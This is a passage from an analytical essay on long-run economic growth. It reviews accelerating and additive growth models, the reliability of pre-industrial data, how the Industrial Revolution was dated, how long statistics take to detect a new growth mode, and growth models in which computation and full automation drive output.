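He does infer that the world economy is less stable than growth theory usually assumes, and that either a large acceleration or a large decline is possible. If the long-run pattern continues, he thinks AI is the most plausible cause of the next acceleration, but he says he does not know whether most technological progress is still to come. He argues that even a little confidence in the accelerating model should raise one's estimate of how likely extreme outcomes are. This is reasonable, but it does not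 support the year 2047 in particular.

### Growth by equal steps

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) uses better data over a shorter period and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He studies total factor productivity instead of output. If American productivity in 1947 is set at 1, it has since risen by about 0.025 every year, which was 2.5 percent growth at first. Forty years later productivity had doubled, so the same increase was only 1.25 percent. On this account, the slowdown in American productivity growth needs no special explanation, because there was no reason to expect a constant percentage.

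An exponential curve and a straight line look alike over short periods. Philippon calculates that, with growth of 2 percent a year and measurement errors of 1 percent, their forecasts take about ten years to separate clearly. He therefore compared forecasts made 10 and 20 years ahead, and the additive (straight-line) forecasts had smaller errors. To check whether this was luck, he simulated 5,000 economies whose productivity grew exponentially. Only 2 percent of them, or 4 percent of those with a productivity slowdown, gave the additive model as large an advantage as the American data did.

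Philippon then extended the series back to 1550, using Britain as the technological frontier until 1930 and the United States afterwards. He found that the steps became larger at three dates. The growth rates below follow from his fitted steps and levels.

| Period | Yearly step (1930 level = 100) | Growth at start | Growth at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1650–1830 | 0.105 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.46 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
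| Since 1930 | 4.18 | 4.2% | 0.9% (2019) |

Philippon links these breaks to general-purpose technologies such as electricity, whose large-scale use he dates to around 1930. His history therefore still has distinct periods, but percentage growth falls within each one. Long-run acceleration comes entirely from the breaks, and the additive model cannot predict the next one.

The early part of the series is weak. Before 1890 Philippon had to infer productivity from British income per person, using assumptions he calls "heroic", including constant hours of work per person. He acknowledges that longer hours may account for some of the growth after 1650. The jump in 1930 also coincides with his switch from British to American data. The step becomes nine times larger at the switch, but in the American data it grew only about three and a half times between the 1920s and 1950. A formal test on the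 American series finds a break in 1933, so the jump is real, but the table exaggerates its size.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, tested the modern part of the claim more thoroughly. They let the yearly increase drift over time in the additive model and the percentage growth rate drift in the exponential one. They used each model to forecast American productivity ten years ahead, repeatedly from 1900 onward, and scored it by the probability it had assigned to the actual outcome. They began by giving the exponential model a 90 percent probability. The evidence up to 1960 did not decide between the models, partly because the jump in the 1930s looked like exponential growth. From the 1970s the evidence increasingly favored the additive model, and by 2022 its probability was close to 1. The result held when they allowed for sudden breaks in the trend, even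 with one more break in the exponential model than in the additive model.

The additive model also did better in most of the 23 countries with long records, with Ireland the notable exception. In Taiwan, productivity rose in almost a straight line through decades that people usually call a growth miracle. China's record was ambiguous, because its productivity began to rise quickly only around 1980 and sped up again after 2000. Jones and colleagues found that American professional forecasters' predictions also match the additive model.

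The tests reject strongly curved growth, but the researchers concede that they could not reject a gentler curve. The tests also cover productivity rather than total output. When productivity rises by equal amounts, firms also add capital, so output per hour rises by slowly increasing amounts. Additive growth since 1930 is therefore compatible with a much longer acceleration, and it would explain why output since 1990 has fallen short of Roodman's predictions. But if productivity keeps rising by the same amount, its percentage growth will approach zero.

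### How far to trust output figures before 1800

Evidence for a long acceleration depends on figures for centuries when almost nobody counted people or income. Kremer and Roodman take population after 10,000 BC largely from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and Hanson (2000) uses the same figures via De Long. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but Roodman points out that this is largely because scholars copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traces Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

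Roodman borrows error ranges for population from a database that climate researchers use: 100 percent in 10,000 BC, 75 percent in AD 1, 25 percent in 1700 and 5 percent in 1900. Errors well within those ranges could change estimates of past growth. If there were 255 million people in AD 1 instead of the estimated 170 million, population barely grew over the next thousand years. If there were 113 million, it grew about 20 times as fast as in the first case.

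Income per person is even less certain. Maddison estimates that it fell between AD 1 and 1000 and then rose strongly by 1500, whereas De Long's method gives a large rise followed by a small one. Roodman assumed $400 a year in 10,000 BC and filled gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. In his series, average income falls between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans became richer after the Black Death.

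The oldest figures may contain plain mistakes. Hanson's figure of half a million people around 750,000 BC comes from a 1984 paper, but Roodman noticed that the area and population density in that paper multiply to 9.65 million.

To test whether such errors matter, Roodman lowered all his output figures, by nearly two-thirds for the earliest and about 1 percent for the latest, and then raised them by corresponding factors. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median explosion date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This suggests that a general bias in the early figures would not change the results much. The test does not cover errors that overstate one century's population and understate the next's, which are the kind that could create or hide an acceleration before 1700.

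### A long trend or a single transition

Garfinkel argues that the figures are too poor to show continuous acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. When he fitted the formula to population up to 1700, his range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so steady exponential growth was consistent with the data. He also looked at archaeological estimates based on radiocarbon dates, some of which show surges in particular regions as farming intensified. He considered these estimates weak evidence against continuous acceleration, but did not trust them much either.

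He leans towards the view that the Industrial Revolution was a one-time transition, in which some barrier to growth fell or some new feedback began. The Revolution started in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. This is hard to explain if population drives invention. Differences between countries today also show that barriers can matter more than size. South Korea's economy may have grown ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history. Before the nineteenth century, every economy was limited by its reliance on plants for nearly all its energy, whether people ate them, fed them to animals or burned them, and coal removed that limit.

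In the discussion below the essay, Roodman objected that Garfinkel was mostly testing whether B equals 1. Roodman thought it was more important to test whether B is above zero, since any positive value produces an explosion if the trend continues. Garfinkel agreed that this question was more important and said he had only partly revised the essay to reflect it. He had kept B = 1 for the radiocarbon data because they were too rough to distinguish smaller values from zero.

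Roodman is right about the test, but the evidence is still weak under a different one. Garfinkel's range includes zero, stops just short of Roodman's 0.55, and rules out Kremer's proportional growth. Adding the years after 1700 makes B clearly positive, but it would do so whether the Industrial Revolution continued an old trend or interrupted a flat one. Garfinkel similarly says that an accelerating curve will often be the simplest fit to anything whose growth has recently jumped, and will often forecast it badly.

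Paul Christiano defended continuous acceleration in the same discussion. He accepted that the population figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but argued that growth clearly sped up during the centuries with better data. Garfinkel had listed many differences between farming and industrial societies, including energy, education, institutions and research. Christiano replied that a long list of causes suggests gradual change, unless something made them all shift together. Garfinkel answered that they did shift within a few centuries, even if nobody can fully explain why.

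Neither side claims much certainty. Garfinkel considers the two views at least comparably plausible, and Roodman accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, which may all be over. The pre-industrial record is not enough to show which view is right, so the case for either rests mainly on theory and on what happened after 1700.

### The same rise in growth, read three ways

If world growth rose from about 3 percent to 6 percent and stayed there for ten years, someone who divides history into eras could see this as the start of a new growth mode. However, Hanson's curve also allows 6 percent growth within the industrial mode. A new mode would need its own cause, and growth should then settle at its new rate.

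If growth has been accelerating all along, the rise would be the return of an old trend after several slow decades. The return would be only partial, because Roodman's equation implies growth of more than 6 percent for an economy of today's size, rising to almost 9 percent by the time output doubles.

In the additive description, a new era would mean that productivity had begun to rise by a larger amount each year, as it did around 1930. Percentage growth would then start to fall almost at once. On Philippon's fitted line, productivity growth was 4.2 percent in 1930 and half that by 1954, even though the yearly increases did not shrink.

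## How the Industrial Revolution was dated and how soon a new transition could be detected

The Industrial Revolution is the only change of growth mode with good records, so it is the best test of how quickly statistics could reveal another one. After two centuries of studying the British figures, economic historians still date the rise in growth anywhere from the late sixteenth century to the 1850s, which suggests that a new transition could be hard to detect quickly.

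### How estimates of British growth came down

In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published estimates of British national income since 1688. In their figures, output grew much faster than population after 1785, and output per head rose 87 percent between 1760 and 1831. *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley 2003) reports that about twenty years later Nicholas Crafts put the rise at only 29 percent. Because estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century hardly changed, the slower growth implied that total output in 1760 was about 60 percent larger than Deane and Cole thought, and that much of the growth credited to the Industrial Revolution had come earlier.

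Deane and Cole had little direct evidence on eighteenth-century output, so they used substitutes. In a review of their book, *British Economic Growth, 1688-1959*, Harley explains that they based the trend in farming and services, which together made up nearly three-quarters of the index in 1700, on population. For industries that traded abroad, they used the value of imports and exports at fixed official prices. The index grows faster from the 1740s because population did, and speeds up again in the 1780s and 1790s because trade did. But their own study of textiles found that output rose by only a third between 1770 and 1800, while their index of manufacturing more than doubled.

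Estimates of industrial output also gave too much weight to the fastest-growing industries. Records survive for industries that produced 56 percent of industrial output, including cotton and iron, which grew much faster than the rest. An older index scaled up every recorded industry to account for the missing 44 percent, which nearly doubled the weight of cotton and iron. Crafts and Knick Harley scaled up only the other recorded industries.

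In *British Economic Growth and the Business Cycle, 1700-1870*, Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2011) kept this correction and estimated output for every year. They took crop yields and animal numbers from farm accounts and from inventories of the goods people left at death, then added series for industry, trade, finance, government and housing. Their totals are close to those of Crafts and Harley.

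| Period | GDP growth, Crafts and Harley (% a year) | GDP growth, Broadberry and colleagues | GDP per head, single years | GDP per head, ten-year averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| 1760–1780 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 1780–1801 | 1.38 | 1.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1801–1830 | 1.90 | 1.59 | 0.16 | 0.41 |
| 1830–1870 | – | 2.49 | 1.31 | 1.21 |

Most of the rise in total growth before 1830 came from population, whose growth rate quadrupled. Output per head did not grow by 1 percent a year until after 1830. The choice of years also matters. In the last two columns, growth per head in 1801–1830 is 0.16 percent a year when measured between the two end years but 0.41 percent when measured between ten-year averages. Broadberry and colleagues also keep some of the old substitutes. For example, they assume that the output of domestic servants rose in line with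 population.

The revisions cut estimates of productivity growth even more. Crafts (2019), in *The Sources of British Economic Growth since the Industrial Revolution*, compared growth accounts from the early 1980s with new ones. Estimated total factor productivity growth between about 1800 and 1830 was 1.3 percent a year in the old accounts and 0.19 percent in the new. It did not pass 1 percent until after 1856. Steam power added less than 0.02 of a percentage point a year to productivity growth between 1760 and 1830, because few firms used it and early engines were poor. Even these figures are uncertain, and Crafts notes that a rival estimate of working hours would imply that output per hour fell between 1760 and 1800.

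Incomes rose slowly as well. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution*, calculates that output per worker rose 15.9 percent and real earnings 11.6 percent in the fifty years to 1820. However, population was growing by 1.13 percent a year, more than twice the rate the earlier economy could have supported without falling wages. If the old relationship between population and wages had held, real wages would have fallen by about 25 percent. The first sign of the new growth mode was therefore that wages did not fall despite rapid population growth, which is hard to notice without a good model of what would have happened otherwise. Crafts (2021), in *Understanding productivity growth in the industrial revolution*, reviews later research and again finds a gradual acceleration and no sudden "take-off".

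### What economists noticed at the time

Adam Smith, Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo, who wrote during or just before these decades, all dismissed the possibility of prolonged growth, as Wrigley recounts in an article for VoxEU. They had good reason, because land had limited every economy they knew of, and coal was only beginning to remove that limit.

Smith saw that Britain was growing richer, but he thought it was following the same path as the Netherlands. Wrigley considers this a fair reading of the evidence. By the 1670s only about 40 percent of Dutch workers were in farming, a level England reached around 1800, and the Netherlands was more urban in 1700 than England was a century later. The Dutch economy then stagnated for most of the eighteenth century. Someone comparing the two countries in 1776 had good reason to expect British growth to stop too.

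Ricardo expected landowners to absorb any gain in productivity through higher rents. But over the next few decades, rents fell by half as a share of national income, according to *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*. The same work cites Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s, as someone who did notice a great change. By then, output per head had been growing faster for a decade or more.

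These economists had no national accounts, but better statistics would not have helped them much. Accurate figures for output per head up to 1817, when Ricardo published his main work, would have shown growth of a few tenths of a percent a year. Coal use was a clearer sign. England and Wales got almost three times as much energy from coal in 1800 as in 1750. Yet coal already supplied half of their energy in 1700, so an observer relying on coal figures alone could have declared the transition a century too early.

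### Dating the start from wages and population

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, avoid output estimates altogether. They use the wages of unskilled building workers in England and the size of the population, which are among the best-recorded series for the period from 1250 to 1870. In Malthus's account, a larger population on the same land lowers wages, so if wages hold up while population grows, productivity must have risen. In logarithms, their simplest model is

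wage = constant + productivity − α × population,

where α measures how strongly population pushes wages down.

To estimate α, they used the Black Death, which reached England in 1348 and killed a large part of the population for reasons unrelated to wages. Comparing the 1340s with the 1360s gave a value of 0.70, which means that a 10 percent rise in population lowers wages by about 7 percent if productivity stays the same. If population rises by 10 percent and wages do not change, productivity must have risen by about 7 percent.

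In 1630, English wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Wages had risen and fallen enormously in between, but population had moved the opposite way, so there was no net gain in productivity. After 1630, the two began to rise together. Bouscasse and colleagues estimate zero productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent a decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent a decade from 1810 to 1860.

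The 1600 date for the start of growth is approximate. Bouscasse and colleagues searched for a break between 1550 and 1800 and found that 1600 was the most likely decade. Their simplest model gave a 60 percent chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73 percent chance that it came before 1680. They set the second break at 1810 to represent the Industrial Revolution instead of estimating it, so their work cannot confirm when the faster phase began. The version they published in 2025 keeps the start of growth at 1600.

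The size of the second acceleration depends heavily on the model. In the simplest one, productivity growth jumps from 4 to 19 percent a decade. Adding capital lowers the figures to 3 and 16 percent. Also allowing land to become less important after 1760, as coal replaced firewood and animal feed, gives the final estimates of 2 and 5 percent. Their 95 percent ranges, 1 to 4 and 3 to 8 percent, overlap slightly. On this account, much of the Industrial Revolution was a change in the input that limited production, and only part was faster productivity growth. The start of a computational era would be the same kind of change, and it might show up in the prices of land, labour and machines before it showed up in productivity.

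### Different series, different dates

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, fitted straight-line trends to later output estimates by Broadberry's group. Trend growth of GDP per person was 0.03 percent a year before 1663, 0.84 percent from 1663 to 1707, 0.27 percent from 1707 to 1822 and 1.03 percent afterwards. For total GDP, the last break came in 1781, when trend growth rose from 0.60 to 2.04 percent a year. Dated by these breaks, the Industrial Revolution began 41 years earlier in total output than in output per person.

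Crafts and Mills chose these dates by eye, starting from historians' descriptions, and then checked that nearby years did not fit better. They did not trust automatic methods with data in which one year's deviation carries over into the next. David Greasley and colleagues had earlier run a formal search that allowed exactly two breaks, and found them in 1582 and 1853. Greasley and Oxley treated 1780 to 1851 as a distinct epoch because shocks to industrial output had lasting effects in those years and faded in others. Crafts and Mills reply that a large rise in trend growth is a better sign of an industrial revolution than a change in how long the effects of shocks last. They are right if the question is about growth modes, since how long those effects last has little to do with how fast an economy grows.

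The margins of error also depend on the method. Crafts and Mills first fitted a smooth curve to the data without assuming any breaks. The standard error of the trend growth rate was about 0.8 of a percentage point, and differences in growth between periods were never statistically significant, even between the Middle Ages and the nineteenth century. The errors grew so quickly at either end of the series that Crafts and Mills showed results only for 1300 to 1900. The straight-line trends have margins of less than a tenth of a point after 1707, but only because that method assumes output returns to a fixed line after every shock. Someone trying to detect a transition as it happens is working at the end of the series and does not yet know where the new line is.

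### Finding a break when nobody knows its date

A structural-break test can search for the date when average growth changed. Suppose a researcher has yearly growth rates for 1947 to 2025. She picks a candidate year, such as 1973, and calculates average growth before and after it. Two averages always fit at least as well as one, so she measures how much the squared errors shrink, relative to the normal variance of a single year's growth. She repeats this for other candidate years and keeps the one with the largest improvement. Then she compares that improvement with what chance would produce in a series with no break.

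If she had named 1973 in advance, an improvement of 3.8 would be significant at the 5 percent level. But she searched dozens of candidate years, and the best of them will often show a large improvement by chance, so she needs an improvement of nearly 9. To find further breaks, she can repeat the search within each part of the series.

Researchers usually exclude the first and last 15 percent of years as possible break dates, because an average of two or three years is too erratic to compare. In this example, the standard test therefore excludes any break in the last 12 years, the period that matters most for detecting a new growth mode. If growth typically varies by 2 points from year to year, a three-year average has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so an ordinary boom could easily be mistaken for a new trend.

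### How many years it would take

A simpler calculation gives a lower limit on the wait. Suppose growth has averaged 2 percent, yearly figures have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and one year's deviation does not help predict the next. Suppose also that the old average is known exactly and that somebody has named the date of the possible change in advance. The test looks only for a rise, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The number of years needed is

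n = ((1.64 + 0.84) × 2 / rise in growth)².

Here 1.64 is the number of standard errors that limits false alarms to 5 percent, and 0.84 is the number added to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. The last column of the table assumes a correlation of 0.3 between successive years.

| New growth rate | Years needed if years are independent | Years needed if years are correlated |
|---|---|---|
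| 3% | 25 | 46 |
| 4% | 6 | 11 |
| 5% | 3 | 5 |
| 15% | under 1 | under 1 |

For example, if growth rises to 5 percent, the three-year average must exceed 3.9 percent to pass the test, which it will do about four times in five. The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the rise, so a rise three times as large takes a ninth as long to detect. Explosive growth would be obvious in the first full year of data, and the doubling times of weeks in Hanson's forecast would be obvious even sooner.

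A change like the British one would be much harder to detect. On Crafts and Mills's trend, growth in GDP per person rose by 0.76 percentage points in 1822. With the same assumptions, detecting that rise would have taken about 43 years, until 1865. According to Crafts's growth accounts, labour productivity growth was 0.21 percentage points higher in 1780–1800 than in 1700–1760, and a rise that small would take more than 500 years to confirm. These estimates are probably too low, because British output varied by more than 2 percent from year to year.

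Real data would also lengthen the waits in the table. Researchers have to estimate the old average from a limited number of years, and with 50 years of earlier data, the wait to detect a rise to 3 percent grows from 25 years to about 49. If they also have to search for the date of the change, they need a stricter threshold, which lengthens the wait further.

Booms and recessions usually last more than a year, so a year of high growth often follows another. Each new year of data therefore adds less information than it would if years were independent, and a change in the growth trend takes longer to detect. If the correlation between growth in neighbouring years is r, the wait is longer by a factor of roughly (1 + r)/(1 − r). A correlation of 0.3 nearly doubles the wait, and 0.5 triples it.

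Revisions pose a different problem, because more years of data do not remove an error that runs in the same direction every year. Crafts reports that a recent change of price index raised estimated British growth between 1948 and 1973 by about 0.3 of a percentage point a year, and that counting research spending as investment raised it by another 0.15. Statisticians made these changes decades later. If an error of that combined size hid part of a one-point rise in growth, the measured rise would be 0.55 of a point and detecting it would take over 80 years. Errors can also create a false rise. Deane and Cole's estimate of productivity growth for the early nineteenth century was about a point too high, and it stood for roughly two decades.

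Testing more series makes a false alarm more likely. Each test has a 5 percent chance of one, so someone who tests twenty unrelated countries or industries has a 64 percent chance of finding at least one rise that is due only to luck.

### The American surge of 1995 to 2004

A real rise in growth can also end before anyone knows whether it will last. American output per hour outside farming grew about 1.5 percent a year from 1973 to 1995, about 3 percent a year from then until 2004, and about 1.5 percent a year for the next fifteen years.

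Computers were at first the main cause of the rise in American productivity growth in the late 1990s. Chips improved unusually fast, the price of computing fell, and firms bought a lot of equipment. In 2000, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel of the Federal Reserve estimated that making and using information technology explained about two-thirds of the one-percentage-point rise. Retailers and wholesalers contributed much of the rest, as large chains used scanners and computerised stock control to sell more goods with fewer workers. Firms cut their spending on technology after 2000, but productivity grew even faster in 2002 and 2003 as they reorganised work around the equipment they already had.

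Many business writers and some economists announced a "new economy", in which computers and the internet had permanently raised growth without causing inflation. A few thought recessions might become rare. Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, was more careful, saying in January 2000 that people looking back from 2010 might see a once-in-a-century acceleration of innovation or another speculative bubble. Technology shares began to collapse two months later, but the productivity surge continued for another four years, so the stock market was a poor guide to when the surge would end.

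Statistical tests did not predict the end of the surge either. In 2001 the econometrician Bruce Hansen found strong evidence of a break in the productivity of American manufacturers of durable goods between 1992 and 1996. He was right that growth had changed, but a break test applies only to the years in the data. For a rise of 1.5 points, the formula above gives a wait of 11 years, two years longer than the surge lasted. With a yearly deviation of 1.5 points, which is closer to the American record, the wait is about six years. An observer who started counting in 1995 would then have confirmed the new trend around 2001, with only about three years of it left.

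Nine years of extra growth left American productivity about 14 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. The surge was therefore a one-time rise in the level of output. Even at its fastest, it only brought productivity growth back to about the rate of the 1950s and 1960s. It also did not extend to Britain, where firms could buy the same computers. In Crafts's figures, British output per hour grew 2.18 percent a year from 1973 to 1995 and 2.08 percent a year from 1995 to 2007.

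## How computation could become a separate engine of growth

Computers raised American productivity growth for nine years after 1995, and then it returned to its old rate. To start a growth mode of its own, computing would have to change what limits output. Economists have described several ways this could happen. Jakub Growiec, of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, argues that the change began around 1980.

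### Growiec's digital era

In *The Digital Era, Viewed From a Perspective of Millennia of Economic Growth*, Growiec adds a digital era to the foraging, farming and industrial ones. He argues that each era opened a new dimension of economic development and changed the main inputs to production. Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka (2024), in *Hardware and Software*, turn this idea into a model. Making anything takes physical action, which uses energy, and instructions for that action, which are information. They call whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software:

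output = F(hardware, software).

Hardware here includes human muscle as well as engines, buildings and computer chips, and software includes human thought as well as computer programs. An economy needs both, and the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, so the scarcer of the two holds output back. But one kind of hardware can replace another, as when a motor replaces an arm, and a program can replace a person's reasoning if it produces the same instructions.

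Growiec calls the replacement of muscle by machines mechanization, and the replacement of thought by programs automation. Most other economists call both automation. *Industry 4.0?* gives the excavator as an example of mechanization and Microsoft Excel as an example of automation. An excavator does the work of many people with shovels, but its driver still decides where to dig. Excel does arithmetic that clerks used to do in their heads, while managers still decide what the results mean for the firm.

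In this account, a different input limited output in each era. Before about 1800, muscle and land were the limit, and even unlimited knowledge could have raised output per worker only to a fixed ceiling. Engines removed that ceiling. Machines then accumulated faster than knowledge and skill, so thought became scarce and educated workers earned more. Around 1980, firms began to use computers widely enough for programs to take over some of the thinking. Copying a program costs almost nothing, so the supply of programs can grow as fast as the stock of computers that run them, whereas the supply of human thought depends on population and education. If programs could eventually do all the thinking, compute would become the scarce input and a computational era would begin.

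In this scheme, AI continues an existing era rather than starting a new one. Growiec and colleagues compare it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which came a century after the first steam engines and greatly increased the effect of a revolution already under way. AI programs learn from data and can take over work that nobody could reduce to fixed rules, but like earlier programs, they still give instructions to machines.

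As evidence for the 1980 date, Growiec and colleagues note that general-purpose computing capacity grew by 58 percent a year in the following decades. The digital share of the world's information rose from less than 1 percent in the mid-1980s to more than 99 percent thirty years later. Over the same period, labour shares fell, profits and markups (the gap between prices and costs) rose, and many routine jobs disappeared. The computing figures show very fast growth in one sector, which meets only the easiest test of whether a new era had begun. Growiec and colleagues used American data to try to answer the harder question of whether the main source of growth had changed.

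### What the American accounts show

Growiec and colleagues divided labour into muscle and thought by combining ratings of how manual each of about 1,000 occupations is with hours worked. They counted buildings as hardware and intellectual property as software. They split each of 25 kinds of equipment between the two according to who used it, counting more of it as hardware the more manual its users' jobs were. The table shows how much each input added to yearly GDP growth between 1968 and 2019, in percentage points. The second version uses West German data to account for jobs themselves becoming less manual.

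| Source of growth | Main version | Version in which jobs change |
|---|---|---|
| Human thought | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Digital software | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| Machines and buildings | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Human muscle | 0.17 | −0.11 |
| Unexplained | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| GDP growth | 2.71 | 2.71 |

The tiny unexplained part is less impressive than it looks, because Growiec and colleagues chose the model's parameters to match average growth. They also assumed that technology makes human thought and programs 1.5 percent more effective every year. This assumed improvement accounts for more than half of the 2.8 percent yearly growth in human thought.

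The software category is also very broad, because the method classes most of what office workers use as software, whether or not it contains a chip. In the main version, digital software rose from about 43 percent of American capital in 1968, when few firms owned a computer, to 48 percent in 2019. The second version gives a rise of 34 percentage points instead of 5, which is easier to believe but depends on applying German job data to the United States.

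The accounts do not show a break around 1980 either. Digital software added most to growth in the 1970s and again from the 1990s to the mid-2000s, and has added less since. Growiec and colleagues speculate that this is a lull before a wave of AI-driven automation.

To fit the data, Growiec and colleagues also needed an elasticity of substitution between human thought and digital software of only 0.36. At that value, more programs make human thinkers more valuable, and adding programs without adding thinkers soon stops raising output. By these estimates, human thought was still limiting American output in 2019, so a computational era had not yet begun, although the digital era may have begun around 1980 in the sense that programs started to replace some thinking. The low elasticity also makes the falling labour share weaker evidence for the digital era, since they say that progress in software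 currently pushes that share up. It would push the share down only once programs could fully replace thinkers.

### A new era or more of the same

Many writers treat computers as a later stage of the Industrial Revolution. They usually describe a first wave of steam engines and railways from about 1770, a second of electricity and combustion engines from about 1870, and a third of computers and the internet from about 1960. The economist Robert Gordon believes all three waves had a major effect on productivity. Klaus Schwab, the founder of the World Economic Forum, adds a fourth wave, of AI and cloud computing, from about 2010.

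Growiec objects that this numbering hides a difference in kind. In his account, steam and electricity increased the power to act, while computers increase the power to process information. Any number of people can use the same information at once without using it up. This argument is only partly convincing, because the design of a steam engine was also information that anyone could copy. The more important difference is that a computer can act on information without a person in between.

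In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treat the automation of physical and mental work as a single process. They see AI as the latest form of this process, which has lasted at least 200 years, from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. Production consists of many tasks, and machines take them over one after another.

Anyone who holds this view has to explain why two centuries of automation did not make growth accelerate throughout the twentieth century. Aghion and colleagues answer that people spend a smaller share of their income on goods that machines have made cheap. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Growth stays steady, and capital's share of income levels off at about a third even as machines come to do nearly every task. AI could therefore continue the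 same process of automation without visibly changing the national accounts.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much of past growth came from this process. They find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. If American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The estimate depends on knowing which tasks firms automated in which year. For this, Jones and Tonetti relied on answers from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call "heroic".

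If they are right, replacing workers with machines was already the main source of productivity growth long before 1980, and nothing distinctive happened when computers arrived. Growiec's best reply is about the future. When machines replaced muscle, workers moved into jobs that required thought. Growiec and colleagues argue that workers could not adapt the same way if machines could think as well, because there would be no third kind of work to move into.

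Aghion and colleagues also find that growth takes off if machines do everything, so the two accounts have the same end point. Whether a new era has begun therefore depends less on whether computers belong to the Industrial Revolution than on whether automation will ever be complete.

### Growth when machines do all the work

If machines do every task, including making more machines, output is A × K, where K is capital and A is again the yearly output per unit of capital. Investment adds sAK to capital each year and wear removes dK. Dividing by K gives the formula for an economy run by machines:

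growth rate = s × A − d.

Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. If a quarter of output is invested and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, an A of 0.33 gives the familiar growth rate of about 3 percent. If capital produces output equal to its own value in a year, A is 1, growth is 0.25 × 1 − 0.05, or 20 percent, and output doubles in under four years.

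Capital grows according to the same formula in today's economy, but A, the output per unit of capital, falls when capital grows faster than the supply of effective workers. Suppose capital doubles while the number of workers and technology stay the same, and the exponent on capital is one third. Output rises by only 26 percent, so A falls from 0.33 to 0.21. Growth then drops from 3 percent to 0.2 percent, because nearly all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines. If machines did all the work, A would stay at 0.33 however much capital there was, and growth could continue without more workers or better technology.

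Full automation would also change who receives the output. Workers now earn about two-thirds of income, so a dollar of capital that produces 33 cents of output a year earns its owner about 11 cents, or 6 percent after depreciation. If machines did all the work, the owner would receive the full 33 cents, or 28 percent after depreciation. Trammell and Korinek point out that interest rates would have to rise to match, because nobody would lend for much less than they could earn by buying machines.

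Growth may therefore not stay at 3 percent. If such high returns persuaded people to invest half of output instead of a quarter, growth would rise to 11.5 percent. Trammell and Korinek say that saving could rise or fall, although people who live off capital currently save more of their income than wage earners do.

Machines that wear out quickly make fast growth harder. Growiec and colleagues use yearly depreciation rates of 2.6 percent for buildings and 31.5 percent for computers. If all capital depreciated like computers, A would have to exceed 1.26 for the economy to grow at all, and reach about 2.5 for it to grow by 30 percent. These figures are somewhat too high, since part of a computer's depreciation is the value it loses when better models appear. But capital would still have to be far more productive in an economy made mostly of chips than in one made mostly of buildings to produce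 the same growth.

Growiec and colleagues expect growth of 20 to 30 percent a year under full automation. They reason that output would grow as fast as compute, which has grown at about that pace under Moore's law, the long trend of improvement in computer chips. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same framework and ties growth under full automation to the growth of compute and robots. The model implies this link between output and compute, but not the 20 to 30 percent rate. Compute grew that fast while the industry was small and could draw its buildings, electricity and engineers from a much larger economy. In a fully automated economy, growth would depend on how much people invest, how quickly machines wear out and how much each machine produces.

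Scarce natural resources would lower the growth rate, though perhaps not by much. Trammell and Korinek show that if land and materials keep receiving roughly 5 percent of income, as they do now, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by 1 minus the capital share. With technological progress of 1 percent a year, growth would be 1.5 percent when the capital share is one third and 20 percent when it is 95 percent. In this version, growth again depends on technological progress, because machines cannot sustain it on their own.

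Full automation could also come without rapid progress in AI. Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all human work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. Suppose such a machine costs $200,000 a year to own and run, and the worker it would replace costs $50,000. If wages rise 2 percent a year and the machine's cost stays the same, the machine becomes cheaper than the worker after 70 years. Even then, firms would need time to build enough machines. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from the research group Epoch AI, includes the cost of adjusting investment quickly, which the simple growth formula leaves out.

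All of this depends on machines doing every essential task. Growiec finds that growth does not accelerate if some cognitive task always requires a person. It stays close to its present rate, slows or stops, depending on whether old ideas make new ones easier to find and on how quickly knowledge is lost.

### When machines also do the research

Under full automation, growth is fast but steady if A is fixed, and it accelerates if improving technology raises A. Aghion and colleagues show that output then grows at g + sA − d, which is the rate g at which A rises plus the growth rate of capital. If A starts at 0.33 and rises 2 percent a year, growth starts at about 5 percent and reaches 13.5 percent after 35 years. It passes 30 percent only after about 70 years, so explosive growth could take a lifetime to arrive even after machines had taken over all production.

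Machines that did research could shorten this wait. Trammell and Korinek use a standard formula for the growth of technology:

growth rate of A = c × R^λ / A^β.

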